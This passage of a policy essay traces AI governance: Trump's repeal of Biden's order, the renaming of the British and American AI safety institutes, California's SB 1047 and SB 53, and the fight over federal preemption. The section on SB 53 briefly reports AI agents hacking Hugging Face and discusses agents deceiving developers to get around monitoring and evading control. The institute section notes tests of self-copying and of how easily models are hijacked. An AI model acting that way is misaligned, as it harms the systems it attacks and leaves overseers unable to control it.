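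Trump's order asked companies to give the government access to their models voluntarily, whereas Biden's had asked for information about them. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Five large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had already agreed to tests with NIST's institute, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In July, NIST also announced a program to grade models in selected areas using data that it does not share (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The public could not easily judge the voluntary scheme, because the White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

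### Two explanations of the repeal

One explanation is that the safety provisions, including companies' duty to report to the government about biological weapons, were lost because Biden had put them in the same order as his promises on racial equity. The order of revocation supports this, because Trump attacked DEI in it and did not mention the reporting duty. He later wanted references to DEI removed from NIST's framework, but not those to security. He also kept research on controlling AI, which an administration opposed to all AI safety work would probably have cut.

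However, the list of 78 documents is weak evidence of Trump's motive. It includes several orders on who runs a government department if its head cannot serve, which have no obvious connection to DEI, borders or climate. Trump may have wanted to remove much of what Biden had signed, whatever its contents.

The other explanation is that Trump would have repealed the reporting duty anyway as a burden on industry. The platform's complaint about innovation, the title of the replacement order and the Action Plan's phrase about an onerous regime all support this. The duty was fairly light, but the word "foreshadowed" in the Action Plan suggests that officials were more worried about the rules that might follow it.

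The order of June 2026 is better evidence, because it shows how the administration treated a safety measure without equity provisions. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made testing before release mandatory. A later draft made it voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days. Trump called off the signing of that draft in May. Officials and industry advisers had argued that three months was too long for companies that release models so quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Why US President Donald Trump has issued order seeking oversight*, and Trump feared losing ground to China.

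CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks was among those who lobbied against the earlier draft. He called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. These objections concerned cost and competition, and were enough to weaken the measure without any appeal to DEI. Industry was divided, though. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models, which in The Decoder's view would also favour large companies over smaller rivals.

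The comparison with 2023 has two weaknesses. First, a review before release can delay a product, whereas Biden's order required companies to provide records. An administration that rejected reviews might have tolerated a records requirement, and Trump's clause against licensing does not mention reports. Second, by 2026 conservatives had spent years hearing "AI safety" used for limits on speech, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of trying to bring in woke AI. Some of the resistance to mandatory testing could come from that association, even if nobody said so.

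Still, officials had more reason to fear frontier models after Mythos than in January 2025. If they would not make testing compulsory after Mythos, they probably would not have kept a compulsory reporting duty a year earlier, even in a separate order. The burden explanation is therefore more likely to be why the duty disappeared and did not return.

The equity provisions probably mattered more to how the repeal happened. Because both concerns were in one text, Trump could end the reporting duty in an order about DEI without giving a reason. If the duty had been in a separate text, he might have had to decide on it separately. Biden had asked for a separate national security memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work, and on 20 January Trump sent all of Biden's national security memoranda to a review, with recommendations due within 45 days. Because the review covered them all, whatever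 their subject, this gentler treatment isn't evidence of his opinion of their contents.

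## The British and American AI safety institutes change their names

Two days after President Biden signed his order on AI, the British government opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By the time it closed on 2 November 2023, Britain and the United States had each announced a government AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The two governments meant different things by "safety", and in 2025 both removed the word from their institute's name. Both also distanced the institutes from work on bias, keeping the work on severe dangers but separating it from politically contested present-day harms.

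### Two meanings of safety at Bletchley

The British government limited the summit to frontier AI. It invited governments, leading AI companies, researchers and a very few civil society representatives, according to *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* by ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression. ARTICLE 19 argued that a host concerned about safety should first roll back its own mass surveillance systems.

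More than 100 organizations, including trade unions and human rights groups, protested against the AI summit in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), a press release from one of the letter's organizers, gives their main complaint, that the summit had marginalized the communities and workers most affected by AI. UNI Global Union, a signatory, quotes the letter's description of the event as "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". Sunak could have answered the objection to the guest list without accepting the objection to the subject, by inviting more unions and patients' groups to a summit on frontier models.

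US Vice President Kamala Harris took up the objection to the summit's subject on its first day, in a speech at the American embassy in London. A White House official's background note (American Presidency Project, 2023) lists the speech's first goal as defining AI safety to cover the "full spectrum of risk", from potential catastrophes to existing discrimination and misinformation. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) reports that she began with cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which people often call existential threats because they could endanger humanity. She then applied the word "existential" to present-day harms. Her examples, reported by RNZ (2023), included elderly people who lose health care because of a faulty algorithm and women whose abusive partners threaten them with fake explicit photographs. She also described a public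 that could no longer tell fact from fiction and asked, "is that not existential for democracy?"

Harris called a harm "existential" if it threatened the life or liberty of the person suffering it. In AI safety, the word usually refers to the survival of humanity. Her usage avoids ranking a distant catastrophe above a patient's loss of treatment, but it does not help an official decide how to divide a budget between preventing the two. It also included disinformation in AI safety at a time when many conservatives regarded efforts against it as censorship.

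Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) reports that the American institute was among the measures Harris presented. The Biden administration placed the institute in the Commerce Department, under NIST. It therefore began with a broad official definition of safety, while the British institute began at a summit that critics thought too narrow.

### The American institute in the Senate

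No statute established the American institute, so a new administration could close it. In April 2024 Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate commerce committee, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill to establish it in law. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), lists nine sponsors, four of them Republicans. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy.

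The sponsors had already removed some of what conservatives disliked in Biden's order. Under the April text, the institute would measure the safety, security and privacy of AI systems, test models and write voluntary guidelines. Its listed functions did not include reducing bias, although it would write guidelines to keep AI from violating "privacy rights or other rights". The bill's definition of red-teaming closely followed Biden's but dropped "discriminatory" from his order's phrase "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

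This did not satisfy Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican. Under the bill, the institute would build on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Cruz objected to NIST's guidance for generative AI and, according to MeriTalk, cited its warnings about misinformation, environmental impacts and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases". He complained that the bill would write the powers Biden had given NIST into law and make "a radical AI Safety Institute" permanent.

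Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported the day before the committee met that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the entire bill. The committee rejected his attempt to rescind Biden's order by 14 votes to 12, along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). The committee did adopt his ban on equity requirements. The wording Transformer quotes would require the president to prohibit any federal action, rule or guidance saying that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments".

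Cruz's argument for these changes went beyond opposition to "woke AI". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* summarizes his opening statement, in which he accused large technology companies and the "Radical Left" of working together to give regulators power over AI, to the detriment of entrepreneurs and the race against China. Transformer quotes his view that "these existential dangers are all theoretical" and that wealthy companies exaggerate their products' power while asking the government to save them from themselves. He wanted laws to be "incremental and targeted", like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against non-consensual sexual images, including deepfakes.

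Critics of the 2023 letters had made a similar argument from the left, but most of them did not share Cruz's fear of government. His preference for a law on deepfakes shows that he accepted some rules against present-day harms. Deepfakes have individual victims and obvious wrongdoers, and officials can address them without comparing outcomes by race.

Cantwell replied that Biden's order was not "in any of the legislation before us today". The version the committee later sent to the full Senate cited the order in a clause about sharing government datasets but did not restore its reporting requirement for companies. Under the section on testing, companies could submit models voluntarily, and nobody had to disclose information. Officials running the tests would have to consider whether models trained on biological data could help create a pandemic or a weapon.

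The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that the amended bill passed by voice vote on 31 July, which left no record of individual senators' positions. The committee also sent the bill to the Senate "without written report", according to FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). But Democrats had enough votes to defeat Cruz on Biden's order, so at least some of them must have supported the equity ban or let it pass. They may have thought the ban was worth accepting to get the institute.

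The episode is weak evidence that hostility to equity rules carried over to the testing of dangerous models. If equity had been Cruz's only objection, the ban would have met it, and he would not have needed to propose replacing the entire bill. His other arguments, about federal power, China and company hype, would apply even to an institute that never mentioned bias. Other Republicans were willing to sponsor the bill before it included the ban.

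The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 18 December and went no further before that Congress ended. When Trump took office a month later, the institute still depended on the administration's goodwill.

### Vance in Paris and the new British name

The Bletchley summit's successor in Paris was called the AI Action Summit. On 11 February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told delegates there that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and that established companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. He also said that American AI must be free of ideological bias and not become a tool for censorship. One of his examples was an image generator that depicted George Washington as Black. Similar pictures had embarrassed Google a year earlier.

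Vance used a mistake caused by an attempt to reduce bias as an example in a speech that dismissed AI safety as a theme. This is consistent with the idea that criticism of one issue can carry over to another when both are described with the same word. However, his arguments about innovation and self-interested companies did not depend on the Washington example. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

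Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed his country's institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also get a criminal misuse team. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

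Kyle kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present-day harms with identifiable victims and which nearly everyone regards as crimes. He excluded subjects on which political camps disagree. He therefore did not divide the institute's work by when a harm occurs or whether it is speculative. By excluding freedom of speech as well as bias, he could also reassure people who suspected that AI safety meant censorship.

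Long-term risks stayed in the institute's remit. In a statement to Parliament on 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government cited the international AI safety report led by Yoshua Bengio and accepted that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. This mattered more to people in AI safety than the name did, because a body concerned only with criminals and hostile states would have no reason to study loss of control.

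The timing suggests that Kyle wanted to please Washington, but other motives are plausible. He presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", according to Fortune (2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start. If he was right, the government gave up little by choosing a name that described the institute's existing work more accurately.

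The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Kyle insisted the British institute's work would not change, even as his department announced that bias would no longer be a focus. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among those concerned about the change. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called it disappointing because it moved attention from bias and transparency to crime and national security, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

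In February 2024 the institute had published an account of its methods that included a case study of bias in language models. This supports the critics on one point, since bias was part of the programme, though a small part. Hogarth's statement therefore describes the institute's main emphasis better than its work as a whole.

### The American institute's new mandate

The American institute's language changed before its name did. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a revised research agreement. The earlier agreement had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of partners. In the new one, NIST omitted all three and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

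The deletion of "AI safety" is the clearest sign in the episode that the word "safety" had become a liability. An official who objected only to work on equity could have deleted "AI fairness" and kept "AI safety." But the deletion doesn't show why "safety" had become unwelcome. The officials who removed the word may have associated it with censorship, as many conservatives did, or with regulation.

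On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary tests. It would examine "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI and oppose burdensome foreign rules on American companies.

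The word "demonstrable" could exclude the dangers Cruz had called theoretical. A tester can show that a model finds software flaws, but can only gather indirect evidence that a future model might escape human control. Lutnick did not list loss of control, which the British government had explicitly kept. Seven weeks later, Trump's Action Plan partly addressed this omission by calling for research on the control of AI.

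### What the separation bought

If separation protects work on severe risks, the institutes should have kept or increased their resources, access to models and output after 2025. In most respects they did, although the new names may have contributed little to this.

The British institute was already large before it changed its name. It grew out of a taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million, and by the spring of 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, an annual figure that is not directly comparable with the initial sum. Much of the growth came while the institute still had "safety" in its name. Congress had allowed the American institute no more than $10 million for 2024. Its director left in February 2025, before it had a new name or mandate.

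The institutes depend on companies for access to models, because neither can compel a developer to submit one. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before release. By June 2026 five large developers, including xAI, had agreements with it. When Kyle's department announced the British institute's new name (DSIT 2025), Anthropic promised to continue working closely with the institute. So access survived the name change in both countries and widened in the United States. However, companies had already supported the American institute under its old name, and the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 gave companies and officials a stronger reason to cooperate.

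The institutes' published work is better evidence of what each government protected. In July 2025 the British institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models since the institute's creation. The report covered the models' ability to copy themselves, their use in biology and cyberattacks, and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. The institute therefore kept studying long-term risks and some social effects, although its new name mentioned neither.

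In late 2024 the American and British institutes had jointly published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the months after the renaming, the American institute's most prominent evaluation was of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The institute found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American models and repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives more often. In its Action Plan, the Trump administration had called for tests for this kind of bias.

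More access did not necessarily mean more information for the public, because NIST's grading data and the administration's benchmark for frontier models both remain secret. Officials can justify some secrecy, since a published test for bioweapons knowledge could help developers train for the test or help someone misuse a model. But secret data and benchmarks are of little use to people outside government, including those in AI safety, who want to check a company's claims.

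It is harder to judge whether separating the American institute from equity saved it. Trump dropped most of Biden's measures against discrimination but kept the institute, as one would expect if the separation had protected it. But the institute also had the support of large companies, and its tests served military purposes and the rivalry with China, so the administration might have kept it without renaming it. The evidence that separation protected the institute is even weaker in Britain, because the government that renamed it already supported its work.

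An outside researcher can test a released chatbot for bias, but a government institute may see a model before release, with the developer's cooperation. If the institute does not look for bias then, the developer may be the only one that does. The governments could answer that much discrimination arises later, when an employer or a benefits office decides how to use a model, and that regulators in those fields are better placed to find it. That answer is reasonable for a hiring program but less convincing for a fault in a general model that thousands of employers then use.

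The British institute's work remained political after "security" entered its name, and the word gave critics of military AI a reason to object. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group, pointed to the British institute's new partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. It argued that frontier models themselves threaten national security when armed forces rely on them, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses. On that view, an institute that helps bring such models into defence has little incentive to find them unfit for it.

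## California's SB 1047, a bill limited to catastrophic harm

The British and American governments removed politically contested harms from the remits of existing institutes, whereas California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, left them out of his AI bill from the start. He introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed a weaker successor, SB 53.

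### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, if the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also applied when someone spent more than $10 million on substantial further training of such a model. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described these models as so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

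Developers would have had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
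- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a redacted safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and the bill would have barred its release if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and cloud-computing firms would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model.

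If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 1047 was considerably stricter than Biden's order, which had required companies only to report.

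A hiring program that rejected thousands of Black applicants would almost certainly not have caused critical harm under this definition. Surveillance, lost jobs and fake sexual images would not have counted either. The bill's only language about equity concerned CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for research that was meant to be "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted the bill, which dealt mainly with how companies develop AI, with other state measures on misinformation, abuse or discrimination in what AI produces.

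Wiener defended the omission by pointing to other bills on discrimination, deepfakes and revenge porn. "You can't do everything in one bill," he told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the legislature sent Newsom 38 AI bills that session, including bills on deepfake nudes, AI clones of celebrities and election tampering. AB 2930, a bill against algorithmic discrimination, did less well, though nothing suggests that SB 1047 was the reason. Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024) reports that a Senate committee narrowed it to employment in August, after opposition from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the American Staffing Association.

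### Who supported the bill

The bill's three sponsoring organizations were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI; the youth group Encode Justice; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, argued that companies were already testing their models because of Biden's executive order, and that a statute would keep the tests in place if a later president rescinded the order, as Trump did six months later.

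Supporters also appealed to corporate responsibility, an argument that did not depend on the risk of extinction. A commentary in CalMatters (2024) accused Google and Meta of lobbying against a bill that would turn their own public safety promises into law. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* argued that careful companies are at a disadvantage when careless ones face no penalty. Its signatories reasoned that if the threat of liability stopped a company from releasing a model, the company itself must consider the danger too high.

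SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, was a less obvious supporter. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, reads the union's letter to Newsom as mainly an objection to AI that copies actors' voices and takes their jobs, and suggests the union would have backed almost any bill against AI, however distant from that complaint. If so, anger about a present-day harm carried over into support for a bill that did nothing about it. However, some people in show business signed a later letter that expressed a more specific interest in existential risk.

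Anthropic became more supportive of the bill as Wiener amended it. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such regulation was premature and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. By late August the company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, although it still worried about overly broad enforcement, according to Fortune (2024). By then Wiener had replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one. He had also dropped a planned state division for frontier models, leaving a nine-member board to approve regulations.

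AI ethics organizations were not prominent on either side. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, came close to their concerns when he told Goldman that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable fitted the platform's earlier positions. But he objected to the bill's effects, because charities, public bodies and groups of researchers also train large models, and outsiders learn from those models how AI works.

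### Objections to the risks and objections to the rules

Some critics said the bill addressed the wrong dangers. Andrew Ng, who founded the AI research group Google Brain, told KQED that it regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, wrote to Wiener that it was heavily skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks". CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, reported her criticism with approval. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune (2024) that the bill's omission of bias and deepfakes was most alarming.

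This was the distraction argument of 2023, now used by different people. Gebru and her co-authors had used it to demand more regulation of AI companies. In 2024 a chamber of commerce circulated it, and *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quoted an AI researcher who wanted a narrower bill on "specific near-term harms".

An article in The Nation (2024) replied that nobody would reject a bill on wildfires because it ignored floods, and that the legislature was considering many bills on other harms. It also said that SB 1047 addressed practical dangers such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, not the end of humanity. The bill's definitions support this, since its threshold of $500 million in damage is far below extinction. But some supporters had given critics reason to think the bill was about extinction. The Assembly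 committee's analysis opened with a letter in which AI company employees warned of human extinction, and praised the bill as a strong answer to that danger.

Other critics objected to the cost of the rules and their effect on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The investment firm a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator warned that the bill would hurt startups and open-source development. Li thought it would cripple academic research, partly because of the shutdown requirement. The final version of that requirement was milder than critics suggested, because it covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled.

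Other parts of the bill gave more reason to worry about open models. Developers would have been barred from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a modified copy, would enable critical harm. A company that published its model would therefore have had to consider what strangers might do with it after cheap retraining. Anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model would have become responsible as a developer, but removing a model's safeguards can cost much less.

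Lofgren also objected that the bill relied on federal and industry guidance for safety testing that did not yet exist. Campaigners for the bill replied to a group of House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight*, arguing that society should not wait for perfect information and that developers would only have to take reasonable care. This may be right in principle, but a company facing a $10 million penalty would still want to know in advance what a court would consider reasonable.

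Wiener could have met Li's complaint about bias by adding a chapter on discrimination, but that would not have resolved her complaint about academic research or a16z's about startups. Covering more harms would also have given companies more duties to object to. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably have opposed the bill whatever it contained.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

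In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave several reasons for vetoing the bill, two of which concerned its narrow scope. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and so it might make the public feel safer than it was. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data.

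The second of these reasons comes closest to a complaint about missing present-day harms. The bill would have covered a huge model that suggests recipes but not a small program that screens tenants, even though only the small program makes critical decisions about people. But Newsom did not ask for rules against discrimination. He spoke approvingly of the session's bills on elections, deepfakes, privacy, infrastructure and jobs, and said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the past 30 days. Since he considered other laws suitable for those harms, their absence from SB 1047 was hardly a reason to reject it.

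He also thought the bill was too strict, because it would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, and he feared it would harm innovation in a state that was home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies. He also wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) describes him as finding the bill both insufficiently broad and overly sweeping. These criticisms can be consistent if a system's size is a poor guide to its danger, because a rule based on size would then cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

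In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger TheZvi disputed the alternative of regulating how people use models. He argued that if a company develops a dangerous model carelessly, later rules on its use will be impossible to enforce on the users or the model. His argument is strong for a model that can help make a pathogen but weaker for a hiring program, because an official can inspect how a known employer uses it.

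Newsom rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, with Li as one of its three leaders. Wiener based SB 53 partly on the group's June 2025 report, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The table compares the two measures, using the text of the new law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

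| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; full duties only for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties or, in some cases, $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
| Safety plan | Must show how the developer will take reasonable care | Must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk; the developer must follow it |
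| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed with a published report |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
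| Changes to the thresholds | State agency, with the board's approval | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Cloud-computing firms | Must identify large customers | No duty |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

Companies no longer had to meet a state standard of care, but they had to publish their own safety rules and could face a penalty for breaking them. Wiener weakened the bill further while it was before the Assembly, for example by removing independent audits due to start in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million.

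The definition of an incident also changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 counted a model's unrequested actions if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, while SB 53 counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Under SB 53, OpenAI would probably have to report such an attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

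SB 53 still leaves out discrimination, surveillance and job loss. It is also more explicit than SB 1047 about long-term risks, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it covered too little or dealt with speculative dangers, he should have disliked SB 53 for the same reasons. SB 53 did drop the $100 million cost threshold, so a cheaply trained model could fall under its lighter duties, but it did nothing about small models or risky uses. The burden on companies therefore explains the veto better. A year of progress in AI and the working group's report may also have made it easier for him to accept that the danger was real.

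### The new coalition and the votes

Anthropic supported SB 53 outright. It told the Assembly committee that the bill relied on disclosure, unlike the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and that it would make rivals follow practices Anthropic already had. The committee also listed as supporters the state federation of labour unions, Oakland Privacy, the children's media group Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, and AI safety groups such as Redwood Research. Organizations concerned with present-day harms thus supported a bill that did not address them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel".

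Business groups changed their argument. The state chamber of commerce, TechNet and another trade association complained that the bill exempted companies with less revenue and so failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". They gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. The part of their letter that the committee reproduces does not call catastrophic risk hypothetical. They also objected to the penalties, the protection of trade secrets and the 15-day deadline. Doubts about the danger had probably never been their main reason for opposition, since they still wanted changes after accepting that it was real.

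Party politics played a smaller role in California than in Washington. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four sponsors of SB 1047, all Democrats, yet the state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) shows that three Republicans did not vote on it in June. They also did not vote that day on SB 942, a bill about identifying AI-generated content, so their reluctance was not limited to bills about catastrophic risk.

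By August the opposition had grown. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. At least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for the bill in the Assembly. Opposition to SB 53 also grew, from a 37 to 0 vote in the Senate to a final count of 29 to 8, according to the article *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Both bills were amended between votes, so the later opposition may have been to particular amendments.

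Leaving present-day harms out of SB 1047 removed one target for critics. Ted Cruz attacked the federal institute that summer over equity and bias, but the main public arguments against SB 1047 were about cost, open models and speculative risk, and many came from Wiener's own party. The bill is a weak test of whether separating catastrophic from present-day harms reduces partisan opposition, because Democrats controlled both chambers in California and did not need Republican votes. Republicans could also oppose the bill simply because they disliked regulating companies. The omission let critics such as Li and Lofgren object that the bill neglected present-day harms, which they could not have said of Biden's order, but it probably did not decide the outcome, since SB 53 had the same omission and became law.

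It also did not stop national politicians from associating such laws with the left. Within weeks of Newsom signing the law, David Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to bring in woke AI through Democratic states. The law contained no rules on bias, so the association came from the company and the states involved. The Trump administration was soon trying to override state AI laws more generally.

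## The fight over a federal ban on state AI laws

The campaign to override state AI laws with federal law, known as preemption, began in Congress several months before Newsom signed SB 53. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that carried much of President Trump's domestic agenda. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

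Opponents of the ban included child-safety groups, artists, privacy advocates, conservative populists and state officials from both parties. They did not agree on which AI harms mattered most, but they didn't need to, because blocking the ban would let each group keep the state laws it cared about.

### The moratorium and its opponents

Technology companies including Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies cannot easily follow dozens of different laws. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) adds that startups, unlike large firms, lack legal departments to deal with such laws.

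The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy and civil liberties group EPIC, argued for state regulation in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), and saw no evidence that companies were unable to comply with existing laws.

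State officials had the most direct reason to object, since they would have lost the power to regulate. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. A child-safety statement, *Last week, the Senate helped American families protect their kids online*, argued that states had to be free to protect children while Congress had passed no law of its own. The Writers Guild of America East urged people to call their senators, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, spoke for her state's musicians. Conservative populists such as Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected to federal overreach.

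The moratorium also threatened laws that matter to AI ethics and AI safety. It would have blocked Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and prevented California from passing SB 53 that September.

Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, tried to win Blackburn's support with a compromise, a five-year moratorium that would exempt some state laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* quotes the list of exemptions, which included laws on children's online safety, sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image or voice. The list did not mention discrimination or catastrophic risk, although a general civil-rights law might have qualified.

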